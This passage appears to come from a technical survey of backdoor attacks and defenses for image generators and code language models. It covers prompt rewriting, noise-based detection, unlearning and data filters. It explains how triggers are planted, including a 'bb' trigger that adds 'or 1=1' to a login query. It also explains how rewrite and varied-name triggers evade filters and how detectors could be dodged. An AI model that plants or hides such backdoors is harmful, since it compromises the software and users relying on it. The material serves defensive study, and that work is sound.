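Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, altered each prompt slightly before it reached the text encoder. Their program replaces non-Latin look-alike characters with Latin ones, swaps some words for synonyms or translations ("white cat" becomes "white gato"), and then changes a few letters at random. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to zero for Rickrolling and for Textual Inversion, a personalization attack that gives a word or phrase a new embedding. For VillanDiffusion, the ASR remained about 30%.

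The method works when an attack changes only how the model handles the trigger. In one Textual Inversion backdoor, "beautiful car" produced a chow chow dog, but the misspelling "beautful car" still produced a car.

EvilEdit is harder to avoid this way. The cross-attention matrices it edits map similar vectors to similar outputs, so phrases close to the trigger can also produce the target. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) changed the trigger "beautiful cat" to "pretty neko", and the model still generated the attacker's target, a zebra. On another EvilEdit backdoor, with the trigger "mb pen", synonym replacement left the ASR at 100%, and the full 2024 program left it at 63%. The program also damaged the images, which had an FID of 85 (lower is better). Changing one letter can change a prompt's meaning, for example by turning "cat" into "car" or "pen" into "pan".

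PEPPER tries to reduce this damage by using a language model to replace the prompt with one that has a different meaning but should still produce a similar picture. For example, "latte coffee" might become "beige beverage". It also adds small details to the scene, because some backdoors weaken in long prompts. On the "mb pen" backdoor, PEPPER lowered the ASR to 1% with an FID of 38. Plain paraphrasing gave an FID of only 11 but hardly reduced the ASR.

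The table shows the ASR with long captions, as judged by CLIP:

| Attack and trigger | T2IShield | UFID | PEPPER | UFID and PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Armenian letter resembling "o" | 16% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 40% | 33% | 0% | 1% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 34% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 95% | 0% | 81% | 9% |

EvilEdit also had a low ASR under PEPPER with long captions, but this is weak evidence for the defense, because EvilEdit's ASR there fell to zero without any defense. PEPPER's failure on "latte coffee" is more informative. VillanDiffusion seems to tie a wide range of related phrases to its target, so even a distant rewording may still trigger the backdoor. UFID detects this backdoor easily because the backdoor produces the same picture every time.

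Rewriting also worsens the images generated from harmless prompts. PEPPER's FID on clean captions was between 32 and 43, and it was higher (worse) than T2IShield's for eight of the nine backdoors tested. PEPPER may also fail against SemBD, whose trigger is a whole scene, because a rewrite that preserves the picture would probably preserve the trigger too. Chew and colleagues did not test this, and they name backdoors built to work in long prompts as another open problem.

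### Repairing the model from one triggered prompt

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, designed a detector for outside auditors who can't see a model's weights. The provider gives the auditor a log of the noise that the model predicted at each denoising step, and the auditor computes the mean squared difference between successive predictions:

$$D_t=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\big)$$

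Here $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the prediction at step $t$. These differences follow a stable pattern for ordinary prompts, but a trigger forces the image off its normal course and makes $D_t$ jump at some steps. The detector flags a prompt if, at any step in the first 60% of the generation,

$$D_t>\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $D_t$ over 500 clean prompts. The factor $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 at the step that varies most to 6 at the steadiest one. If $\sigma_t$ is 0.05 at the most variable step and 0.01 at the steadiest, the margins above the mean are 0.125 and 0.06. With a factor of 2.5 everywhere, the margin at the steadiest step would be only 0.025, and small harmless fluctuations would cause false alarms.

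The detector's average accuracy over five attacks was 86.1%, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I. The detector was only about 75% accurate on EvilEdit and on a backdoor planted with DreamBooth, a personalization method that fine-tunes the model. The tests didn't include Rickrolling, which could be difficult to detect because it leaves the denoising network unchanged.

The repair starts from one flagged prompt, and the provider doesn't need to know which part of it is the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer prompts that each contain the flagged prompt word for word. A reference model that behaves normally on the flagged prompt draws a picture for each one, and so does the backdoored model. Fine-tuning then minimizes

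$$\big\|\hat\epsilon(x_t^{\text{ref}})-\epsilon\big\|_2^2+0.1\,\cos\big(\hat\epsilon(x_t^{\text{ref}}),\hat\epsilon(x_t^{\text{bad}})\big)$$

Here $x_t^{\text{ref}}$ and $x_t^{\text{bad}}$ are the two models' pictures with the same noise $\epsilon$ added. The first term trains the model to denoise the reference picture when the prompt contains the trigger. The second term pushes the model's predictions for the two pictures apart. A perfect denoiser would predict $\epsilon$ for both, so pushing them apart makes the model worse at producing the attacker's picture. Without the second term, the average ASR after the repair was 39%.

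The repair uses only the part of the generation where the detector found anomalies and takes about three minutes on one data-center graphics card. In the table, FID compares images from clean prompts with those of a clean model.

| Attack | ASR before and after | FID before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-character trigger | 100% → 0% | 39.3 → 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% → 0% | 41.2 → 46.6 |
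| EvilEdit | 46.8% → 4% | 36.3 → 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% → 2% | 54.8 → 35.1 |

The average ASR fell from 84.9% to 1.5%, while T2IShield's two repair methods left it at 48.5% (Refact) and 23.2% (UCE). Wang and colleagues describe the loss of image quality as mild. The average FID improved slightly, but only because of a large improvement for DreamBooth; clean images became worse for the other three attacks.

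The reference model in these tests was the clean original of the model under repair, so a user could have switched to it instead. A provider who has fine-tuned a model on private data can't do that without losing the fine-tuning. The reference can also be a weaker model. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference, the repair lowered the attack success rate on the larger Stable Diffusion XL to 5.5% or less for all four attacks. A bigger limitation is that the repair needs a triggered prompt, so it can't begin until somebody has used the trigger and the detector has flagged the prompt.

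Wang and colleagues ran three tests of ways to evade the detector:

- **Smoother predictions.** The attacker penalized differences between successive noise predictions during training. Detection became less accurate, but image quality fell sharply with and without the trigger.
- **A different guidance scale.** This setting controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Changing it disrupted detection while the backdoor still worked every time, so the auditor needs separate clean statistics for each value.
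- **A late backdoor.** The attacker trained the backdoor only in the final 40% of the generation, which the detector doesn't check. The ASR was zero, probably because the main content of the image is already settled by then.

The last test used only BadT2I's image patch, so it doesn't rule out a late backdoor that changes fine texture. None of the three tested a backdoor trained to survive the repair.

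### Unlearning a known trigger

A defender who already knows the trigger can use the backdoored model as its own teacher. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, give the teacher a clean prompt and the student, a copy of the same model, that prompt with the trigger added. The student learns to match the teacher's noise predictions and cross-attention maps, with equal weight on each:

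$$\mathcal{L}=0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$$

The trigger isn't in the teacher's prompt, so the teacher has no attention map for it. The team tried three substitutes for the missing map: random noise, a black image (no attention anywhere), and the map of a random word. Noise worked best against a BadT2I backdoor that adds a patch to the picture, and removed the patch from all 100 test images. The black image worked best against a backdoor that turns pictures black and white, and left 93% of the images free of the effect.

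Most of the benefit came from matching the noise predictions, which alone gave 97% for the patch and 90% for the style. 100 images are too few to show that also matching the attention maps improves on this. In a smaller test with 50 prompts, matching only the attention maps removed nothing.

The defender may not need the whole trigger. When the trigger was "New Trigger", training with only "New" still removed the patch from 99% of the images, and training with only "Trigger" removed it from 95%. But the method assumes that removing the trigger doesn't change the prompt's meaning. If the trigger is "beautiful dog", as in one EvilEdit backdoor, deleting it also removes the dog from the prompt, so the teacher no longer generates the right image.

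Spatial attention unlearning, by the same five researchers, also requires knowing the trigger. In *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025) compare the model's unfinished images with and without the trigger to find the affected region, then blend the clean version into it and smooth the edges. This removed the patch from every one of more than 100 images but only partly corrected the black-and-white style, which isn't confined to one region.

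Despite its name, the published procedure edits the image during generation and doesn't retrain the model. It needs the clean version of the unfinished image. A defender who knows the trigger and can generate that version could instead delete the trigger from the prompt, so the method's practical use is unclear. Distillation has a clearer purpose, because the defender can share the repaired model.

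### Damage on prompts without a trigger

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, used the Rickrolling attack to alter a text encoder so that a trigger character would make the model produce black-and-white photographs. The model then became worse at producing them on request. For example, the prompt "A black and white photo of a cat", with no trigger, produced a color picture.

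They measured how far a prompt $x$ had moved in the embedding space:

$$\mathrm{drift}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big)$$

The average drift for 120 prompts that asked for black-and-white pictures was 9.4 times that for 120 similar prompts with neutral words such as "photo". The ratio was 3.2 when the target was a blurry style and 1.5 when it was a dog. The images also matched their prompts significantly less well when the target was black and white, but not when it was a dog. Textual Inversion, which does not change the encoder's weights, had little effect on prompts without the trigger.

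Chen and Zhu explain that the attack is designed to pull triggered prompts toward the target while keeping ordinary prompts in place, and that this distorts the region around the target. General image-quality tests can miss the damage because few of their captions mention the target.

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero after a repair doesn't show that the model works properly again. Chen and Zhu argue that T2IShield's repair, which targets only the trigger, leaves the drift in the encoder's embeddings, although they did not measure a repaired model. Distillation in *Sealing The Backdoor* changes only the denoising network, so it can't restore those embeddings either. A tester who knows the backdoor's target can prompt the repaired model for it in ordinary words and compare the images with a clean model's. If the encoder is supposed to be an unmodified public one, replacing it with the official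 copy would remove both Rickrolling's trigger and the drift.

### Comparing defenses across attacks

The benchmark *BackdoorDM* sorts backdoors in image generators by what they do to the picture: replace it with a fixed image, add a patch, add an object, replace an object, or change the style. It concludes that current defenses have limited effect, but its published defense results cover only backdoors that produce a fixed image or replace an object.

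For replaced objects, the attacks turned dogs into cats in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The benchmark tested the 2024 prompt changes with synonyms only:

| Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 100% |
| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 45.0% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 83.3% |

Replacing words with synonyms doesn't remove the special characters that trigger Rickrolling and BadT2I. The full program replaces look-alike characters, which probably explains why it stopped Rickrolling in its developers' tests. The benchmark doesn't explain why BadT2I's attack success rate rose.

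T2IShield lowered the attack success rate to zero for every object attack, but accuracy on clean prompts also fell to zero, so the repaired models apparently generated nothing that the prompts described. This loss of accuracy may be due to a fault in the test, since Chew and colleagues found that T2IShield preserved clean images fairly well.

Defenses against backdoors that produce a fixed image had mixed results. Elijah largely stopped BadDiffusion from producing its target but had no effect on InviBackdoor, which uses a nearly invisible trigger in the noise. In tests of three attacks, TERD correctly classified every noise input as clean or triggered. For the text-to-image version of VillanDiffusion, T2IShield and synonym replacement both made the output less like the target, but they also worsened image quality, raising the FID by 36 and 110 points, respectively.

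### What carries over to newer generators

Newer generators may be harder to attack with existing methods. In *BackdoorDM*, all five object attacks were weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.0 than on version 1.5, and BadT2I's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 40.3% to 8.3%. A low ASR after a defense is therefore weak evidence that the defense worked unless the tester also reports the ASR without it.

Stable Diffusion 3 predicts a velocity instead of noise, so Wang and colleagues compared successive unfinished images instead of noise predictions. Their detector was 77% and 85% accurate on two BadT2I backdoors, while NaviT2I did no better than chance. They did not test other attacks or the repair on this model.

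Autoregressive image generators build a picture token by token, as a language model writes text. They have no denoising steps, so Backdoor Sentinel has no successive noise predictions to compare. Distillation might match the probabilities of the next image token instead, but that would be a new method. Prompt rewriting should need the least change because it doesn't modify the generator. However, Chew and colleagues tested PEPPER only on Stable Diffusion and leave autoregressive models to future work.

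## Can poisoned code be found before a model trains on it?

A developer can usually find poisoned code before training if the attacker reuses the same odd line or name, because the repetition stands out. KillBadCode, the best of the published filters, caught every such example in its developers' tests. When a later attack used different variable names for each function, KillBadCode missed more than three quarters of the poison. Someone who receives a finished model needs other methods, such as CodePurify and EliBadCode.

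### Labels and insecure lines

Some code models only analyze code. A defect detector labels a function as defective or not, and a clone detector decides whether two functions do the same thing. To poison a defect detector, an attacker adds a trigger to defective functions and labels them "not defective". A code search model ranks existing code by how well it fits a request, and the attacker wants buggy code with the trigger to rank near the top. If the training data has labels, a defender can compare each example with others that share its label.

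A model that writes code has no such labels, and the target may be one insecure line in an otherwise correct program. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that writes a login function from an English description. If the description contains the meaningless word "bb", the model adds `or 1=1` to the database query that checks the password. That condition is always true, so the login accepts any password. The function still runs and lets real users in, so an ordinary test would pass.

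In 2021, Schuster, Song and colleagues showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that an attacker can poison a code completion model by contributing files to its training data. TrojanPuzzle (2023) hid the poison outside the executable code, according to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026). A filter that checks only executable code can't find such poison.

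### Odd code can be legitimate

An attacker can change the pixels of an image freely, but poisoned code should still compile and do the same thing as before, or a developer's tools and tests may reject it. That leaves several kinds of trigger:

- **Dead code:** a line that never runs, such as `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");`.
- **Names:** a variable called `a_rb` instead of `a`.
- **Equivalent rewrites:** `i = i + 1` instead of `i++`.

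An out-of-place word is harder to treat as suspicious in code than in prose, because code is full of legitimate but strange names and abbreviations. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how unlikely each token of a poisoned function was under a language model, and the ordinary token "hex" scored as less likely than the trigger "rb". Dead code is not a reliable sign of poisoning either, since clean programs also contain it, such as a leftover message that never prints.

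This is why ONION, a filter made for prose, does badly on code. It deletes one word at a time and flags any word whose removal makes the text more natural. When Sun and colleagues adapted it to code, it caught 7% to 49% of the poisoned examples and flagged 34% to 86% of the clean ones.

### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures, a method that began with image classifiers, ignores the text of the code and examines how a model represents it. The developer first trains a model on the untrusted data. For each label, the method then does the following:

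1. It takes the model's internal vector $R(x_j)$ for every example $x_j$ and subtracts the average vector $\bar R$.
2. It finds the direction $v$ in which these centered vectors vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has the centered vectors as its rows.
3. It scores each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction:

$$\tau_j=\big((R(x_j)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

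4. It deletes the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the developer believes are poisoned.

The method works if the trigger shifts all the poisoned examples in the same direction, far enough to outweigh the natural variation among examples. Suppose four clean examples have the centered vectors (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a poisoned one has (4, 0). The squares add up to 20 along the first axis and 4 along the second, so $v$ points along the first axis. The poisoned example scores 16 and the clean ones score 1 each.

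Now suppose the clean code is more varied, with second entries of 3 and −3. The squares along the second axis then add up to 36, so $v$ points along that axis. The poisoned example scores 0 and the clean ones each score 9. Adding each example's scores for both directions gives the poisoned example the highest total, 16, compared with 10 for each clean one.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, who first adapted the method to code, found that at least ten directions worked better than one. Later researchers mostly copied that setting. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether it was a good choice. Their models wrote one-line summaries of Python functions, and the backdoor made them describe any function containing the trigger as loading safely from disk. Without a defense, every attack had an ASR of 100%. They tried 28 settings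 against each of nine attacks, retraining a model each time. The table compares the usual setting with the best one.

| Trigger | Share poisoned | ASR, usual setting | ASR, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Same dead code every time | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Same dead code every time | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Dead code varied by a grammar | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Dead code varied by a grammar | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
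| Names adapted to each function | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Names adapted to each function | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The best setting lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in five of the nine attacks, by 50 points on average. Le and colleagues report six attacks and an average of 41.67 points, but both figures include an attack whose ASR was zero either way.

A developer would struggle to find these settings, because the right number of directions depends on how much of the data is poisoned. When 1% was poisoned, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error.

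Le and colleagues suggest estimating the amount of poison from the model's test score. This can work only if the test data comes from the same poisoned source, in which case a heavily poisoned model scores suspiciously well because it gives the attacker's answer where the test expects it. With 10% poison, the score on BLEU, which measures overlap with the expected text, rose from 17.7 to about 26, but with 1% it stayed between 17.4 and 19.5.

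They also looked for a way to compare settings without retraining a model for each. The share of poison caught was a poor guide to the defense's success, with a rank correlation of only 0.31. The share of the remaining data that is clean was a much better guide, at 0.76. Calculating either number requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so the finding helps researchers but not a developer who doesn't know what is in a dataset.

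The good results at 1% didn't fully carry over to a newer model either, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The fixed dead-code trigger still worked every time after filtering, even with improved settings.

### KillBadCode

Sun and colleagues' filter, KillBadCode, deletes tokens as ONION does, but adds up the evidence over the whole dataset. A token that looks odd in one function is probably harmless, but it may be a trigger if it looks odd in hundreds.

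The developer first trains a very simple language model, a 4-gram model, on about 2,000 clean functions. It predicts each token from the three before it. The cross-entropy of a piece of code $c$ with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ is its average surprise per token:

$$H(c)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(t_i\mid t_{i-3},t_{i-2},t_{i-1})$$

KillBadCode deletes each token in turn and recalculates $H$. The total score of a token $w$ is

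$$S(w)=\sum_{c}\ \sum_{i:\,t_i=w}\max\big(0,\ H(c)-H(c_{-i})\big)$$

where $c_{-i}$ is the code without its $i$-th token. KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers and removes every training example that contains one of them. Deleting only the tokens wouldn't be enough, because the attacker's false label or insecure code would remain.

Here is a short function with an inserted line:

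```python
def show(n):
    s = hex(n)
    if rand() < 0: print("fail")
    return s
```

It has 25 tokens. Suppose "hex" has 12 bits of surprise, "rand" has 10, and each of the other 23 has 2, for a total of 68 bits. Deleting a token removes that token's surprise but makes the tokens after it harder to predict.

| Token deleted | Bits removed | Bits added to later tokens | New average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
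| None | – | – | 68 / 25 = 2.72 | – |
| hex | 12 | 3 | 59 / 24 = 2.46 | −0.26 |
| rand | 10 | 3 | 61 / 24 = 2.54 | −0.18 |
| return | 2 | 4 | 70 / 24 = 2.92 | +0.20 |

In this function, "hex" looks more suspicious than the trigger. But suppose 100 of the dataset's 10,000 functions contain the inserted line and 20 contain "hex". If each word has the same effect every time it occurs, the effects add up to about 18 for "rand" and about 5 for "hex".

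Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on five kinds of poisoning in four tasks: defect detection, clone detection, code search and code repair. It caught all the poisoned examples in all 20 cases. It also removed between 0.5% and 23% of the clean examples, or about 7% on average. With 1% of the data poisoned, that is about seven clean examples for each poisoned one. Removing them did little harm to accuracy, which on defect detection went from an average of 61.9% to 61.7%. The ASR on that task fell from 99.2% to 33.5%, close to the 30.8% that a never-poisoned model gets through ordinary mistakes.

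In code repair, the attacker's target was a short program that shuts down the software. After filtering, one attack still had an ASR of 15.2%. This is hard to reconcile with perfect detection, because a model that was never trained on this program is unlikely to produce it. Some poison may have remained in the training data.

A larger language model makes the filter worse. With CodeLlama in place of the 4-gram model, the filter flagged 93% of the clean examples and took 21 hours instead of 20 minutes. Sun and colleagues explain that a large model predicts from the whole context, so one strange token hardly affects it. How the filter splits code into tokens matters even more. With the coarser tokenizer from CodeBERT, an older code model, the filter caught only 8% of the poison on average.

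KillBadCode ignores comments, so it could miss attacks like TrojanPuzzle. It also picks ten tokens every time, so it removes some examples even from a clean dataset.

### Limiting how strongly a model fits the trigger

A developer can instead keep all the data and change the training loss. Yang and colleagues observed that code models learn the common patterns in their data first and fit the trigger later. The usual cross-entropy loss encourages this late fitting. If the model gives an answer probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The model gives a poisoned example's answer a very low probability, so the example can strongly influence training.

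Their loss, DeCE, blends the model's own prediction with the training answer before taking the logarithm. It also uses label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the training answer to the alternatives. A simplified version shows why blending helps:

$$-\ln\big((1-w)\,p+w\big)$$

Here $w$ is the blending weight, say 0.1. The slope of the loss determines how strongly an example changes $p$. For a clean example with $p=0.9$, the slope's size is 1.1 with the usual loss and 1.0 with the blended one. For a poisoned example with $p=0.001$, it is 1,000 with the usual loss and 8.9 with the blended one. DeCE gives more weight to the training answers early on and to the model's own predictions later, when the model would otherwise fit the trigger.

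Yang and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. Without a defense, the password backdoor worked up to 98.8% of the time on CodeT5 when 5% of the examples were poisoned. They report that DeCE protected models better than the other training-time defenses they tried, without making the generated code worse. Combining it with ONION or paraphrasing reportedly helped further. DeCE also reduces how much a model learns from correct but unusual code, so the model could learn a rare programming style less well.

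### Rewrites, varied names and very little poison

Three recent attacks make the poison harder to notice. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a rare but valid coding style as the trigger. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) renames the variables differently in each function. Lee and colleagues choose which examples to poison so that they need fewer.

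| Attack and model | Defense | Share of poison caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites, StarCoder (Ye and colleagues) | Activation clustering | 48% |
| | Spectral signatures | 30% |
| | BadActs | 2% |
| | DAN | 3% |
| Varied names, CodeT5 (Chang and colleagues) | Spectral signatures | 1–5% |
| | ONION | 2–7% |
| | KillBadCode | 18–24% |
| Few examples (Lee and colleagues) | None tested | – |

Activation clustering, BadActs and DAN all look for unusual activity inside the model, as spectral signatures does.

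Ye and colleagues create triggers by rewriting code in styles that are rare in public code. For instance, only 1.7% of the C programs they examined use `i = i + 1`. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate on CodeBERT was at least 93% in four tasks. Two groups of ten participants with a computer science background found 92% and 100% of the examples with dead code, but only 42% and 50% of those with rewrites.

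Ye and colleagues didn't test their attack against KillBadCode or DeCE, but either might fail against it. A rewritten loop consists of ordinary tokens such as "for" and "break", and a filter that removed every example containing one of them would discard much of the dataset. DeCE relies on models learning the trigger late, while Ye and colleagues select triggers that models learn within the first few epochs.

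The obvious remedy is to convert all training code to one style. When the trigger was an unusual form of the "for" loop, converting all "for" loops to another form lowered the ASR from 89.1% to 7.2%. Standardizing a different code feature had no effect. Converting every loop to the trigger's own form raised the ASR to 99.2%, which is odd, because a style that every example shares can't help the model recognize the poisoned ones. In another test, the average ASR fell below 50% when 60% of the clean examples already had the trigger's style.

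A language model can also rewrite the training code to remove triggers. Ten models, including GPT-4o, removed between 48% and 77% of the rewrite triggers, compared with 78% to 100% of the inserted ones. They removed 63% of the rewrite triggers on average, so if 5% of the data were poisoned, 1.8% would still carry a trigger afterward. The attack had an ASR between 70% and 98% with only 1% of the data poisoned. Rewriting millions of files would also be expensive.

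Chang and colleagues' attack varies the names it uses as triggers. The attacker trains a stand-in model on public code and uses it to choose names that should still work when the victim trains on different data. KillBadCode caught nearly all the poison when the trigger was dead code, which reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero. Against the varied names, the average ASR after filtering was still 73.2%, probably because no single name recurs often enough to build up a high total. Sun and colleagues had tested KillBadCode against two adaptive attacks, and it caught at least 93% of the poison in each task. But in one of those attacks, the attacker still chose from the same five tokens, so their totals could build up.

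KillBadCode also raised more false alarms in this test than in its developers' own. Judging from its scores, it flagged 13% to 20% of the clean examples in the tests with dead-code triggers.

Results for spectral signatures are even less consistent. The method caught 82% of the poison from AFRAIDOOR, an older attack that adapts names to each function, in Ye and colleagues' tests on CodeT5, but only 2% to 11% in Chang and colleagues'. The two teams used different tasks, amounts of poison and sizes of CodeT5, so a good result in one setup does not reliably predict the result in another.

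Backdoor attacks on code models can succeed with very little poisoned data. Lee and colleagues score each example by how much the trigger itself moves a stand-in model toward the target, then poison the highest-scoring examples. On defect detection, they poisoned 0.1% of the data, or about 22 functions. With a renamed identifier as the trigger, the attack success rate was 92.8%, compared with 89.2% when the poisoned examples were chosen at random and 63.4% on a model without a backdoor. With dead code as the trigger, it was only 70.7%, compared with 56.7% on a model without a backdoor. On code repair, where a clean model almost never writes the attacker's program, poisoning 0.2% of the data gave attack success rates between 61% and 88%.

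Lee and colleagues tested no defenses, so their results don't show whether the attack evades any. But small amounts of poison may be a problem for KillBadCode, because its totals grow with the number of poisoned examples. In the example above, cutting the poisoned functions from 100 to ten would lower the total for "rand" from 18 to 1.8, below the 5 for "hex". Sun and colleagues tested amounts of poison from 1% to 50%, and Le and colleagues also tested nothing below 1%, so neither filter has published results for the smaller amounts that Lee and colleagues used.

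## What can be done about a code model that is already poisoned?

The user of a poisoned code model can repair its weights, clean its inputs, or check the code it writes. Repair works best for models that label or search code, because the user can list what the attacker might want. Ordinary further training often leaves the backdoor in place. For models that write code, the most successful defense changes how the model chooses each token, but its developers tested it only on a hardware language.

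### Recovering a trigger made of names

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts trigger inversion to code. Its method, EliBadCode, looks for a variable or function name that makes the suspect model give every example the same label. Like Neural Cleanse, it runs a separate search for each label. To test a label, it replaces a name in clean functions that have other labels, and minimizes a loss that is small when the model gives those functions the label being tested.

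The trigger has five tokens, and CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265, so there are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible triggers. EliBadCode first discards every token that can't appear in a valid identifier. For Java, this leaves 15,838 tokens and about $10^{21}$ possible triggers. Without this filter, the search failed and the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

Tokens can't change gradually as pixels can, so EliBadCode uses the gradient only to estimate which replacements would lower the loss. It picks the 64 most promising tokens for each position in the trigger. It then builds 64 candidate triggers that each differ from the current one by a single token, runs the model on all of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It repeats this process 100 times.

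The search could also find an adversarial name that fools the model but isn't the trigger. Such names work mainly in places where the model is sensitive to changes, while a real trigger works almost anywhere. EliBadCode therefore hides each name in the code in turn and puts the candidate trigger where hiding the name changed the loss least. In one test, this reduced the search from 52 rounds to 25. EliBadCode then drops any token from the trigger it found if removing that token barely changes the loss.

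EliBadCode searches for a possible trigger for each label, then uses outlier detection to pick the target label. It is unclear how this works with only two labels, a case in which Neural Cleanse can't single one out. Sun and colleagues report no false alarms, but they tested only six clean models.

To repair the model, EliBadCode inserts the recovered trigger into a fifth of the available clean examples and fine-tunes the last layer to stop giving the target label. On defect detection, this lowered the ASR of a fixed function name from at least 98% to between 0.15% and 2.4%. For AFRAIDOOR's varied names, the ASR fell from about 96% to 10%. Fine-tuning on the same clean examples without the trigger left the fixed name's ASR above 92%. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point. (The paper's abstract gives 0.01%, which doesn't match its results.)

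An ASR near zero is suspiciously low here, because even the never-poisoned model in the KillBadCode tests missed about 31% of defective functions. A repaired model that misses almost none when the trigger is present has probably learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a defect instead of ignoring it. That mistake is safer than the one the attacker wanted, but the trigger would still be affecting the model's predictions.

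EliBadCode also works on code search, where the target is a word in the query, such as "file", and it looks for that word and the trigger together. The attack moved code from around the middle of the results to the top 10%, and the repair moved it back only to about the top 25%.

EliBadCode can't scan a model that writes code, because its loss needs a label or a target word. It also needs the model's weights and about 30 clean examples per label. It searches only for triggers that are names, not inserted lines of dead code.

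### Cleaning the input

CodePurify leaves the model alone and rewrites suspicious code before the model gives its final answer. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodePurify*, start from the observation that a poisoned model's answer depends almost entirely on the trigger, while its answer for clean code depends a little on everything. CodePurify masks each name and each statement in turn and measures how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes:

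$$I_i=\big|\,p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x_{-i})\,\big|$$

Here $x$ is the code, $y$ is the model's original answer, and $x_{-i}$ is the code with element $i$ masked. CodePurify turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_j e^{I_j}}$$

CodePurify then computes the entropy of the shares, which is low when one element dominates. If the entropy is below a threshold, it masks the dominant element, uses CodeBERT to fill the gap with an ordinary replacement, and passes the resulting code to the model.

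As published, this calculation separates poisoned code from clean code poorly. Suppose a poisoned function has six elements, one with a score of 0.68 and five with scores of 0.02. Its entropy is 1.75. A clean function with six equal scores has an entropy of 1.79, but a clean function with five equal scores has an entropy of 1.61, so it looks more suspicious than the poisoned one. Mu and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.1 for users without clean data, but even two elements with scores of 1 and 0 have an entropy of 0.58. Their program may differ slightly from the published calculation.

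Their results are good all the same. The table gives average attack success rates over four attacks and two amounts of poison.

| Task and model | No defense | Best other defense | CodePurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.9% | 63.8% | 44.2% |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.1% | 64.2% | 4.3% |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100% | 57.3% | 18.0% |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100% | 57.3% | 16.9% |
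| Code repair, CodeBERT | 99.5% | 14.6% | 2.4% |
| Code repair, CodeT5 | 99.0% | 14.7% | 2.6% |

The defect detection figures should be read with the same caution as EliBadCode's. Some of the remaining 44.2% is ordinary error, and 4.3% is lower than a correct repair should give. With only two labels, replacing the most important element will often just flip the answer.

CodePurify lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points on average. A check took 0.21 seconds for defect detection, compared with 0.01 seconds for the undefended model. CodePurify needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. It replaces only one element, so a trigger spread over several names would probably survive, but the tests didn't include such a trigger.

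### Triggers that nobody planted

A scanner can also find triggers in code models that nobody attacked, as AMDET did in CLIP. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, ran EliBadCode's search on normally trained models in 44 combinations of model, task and target. For tasks that generate text or code, they chose the target in advance, such as replacing "open" with "close" in a summary.

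The triggers found for defect detection changed 62% or 74% of UniXcoder's answers, depending on the target label, but only 3% or 10% of CodeT5's. When models generated summaries or repairs, most triggers worked less than 10% of the time. One trigger found in a small imitation of GPT-3.5 worked on GPT-3.5 in 12% of cases, while two others failed.

Some of these triggers are ordinary words. In one code search for "Read credentials from file", renaming a variable from `path` to `filename` raised a snippet with a hard-coded, password-like key from sixth place to second. Chen and colleagues trace such triggers to words that appear unusually often with the target in the training data. Removing "filename" from a longer trigger weakened it considerably. But the words most strongly associated with the target worked little better than random ones when used alone, so biased data only partly explains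 these triggers.

The team then tried five defenses against the triggers. The table shows the ASR for defect detection, averaged over both target labels.

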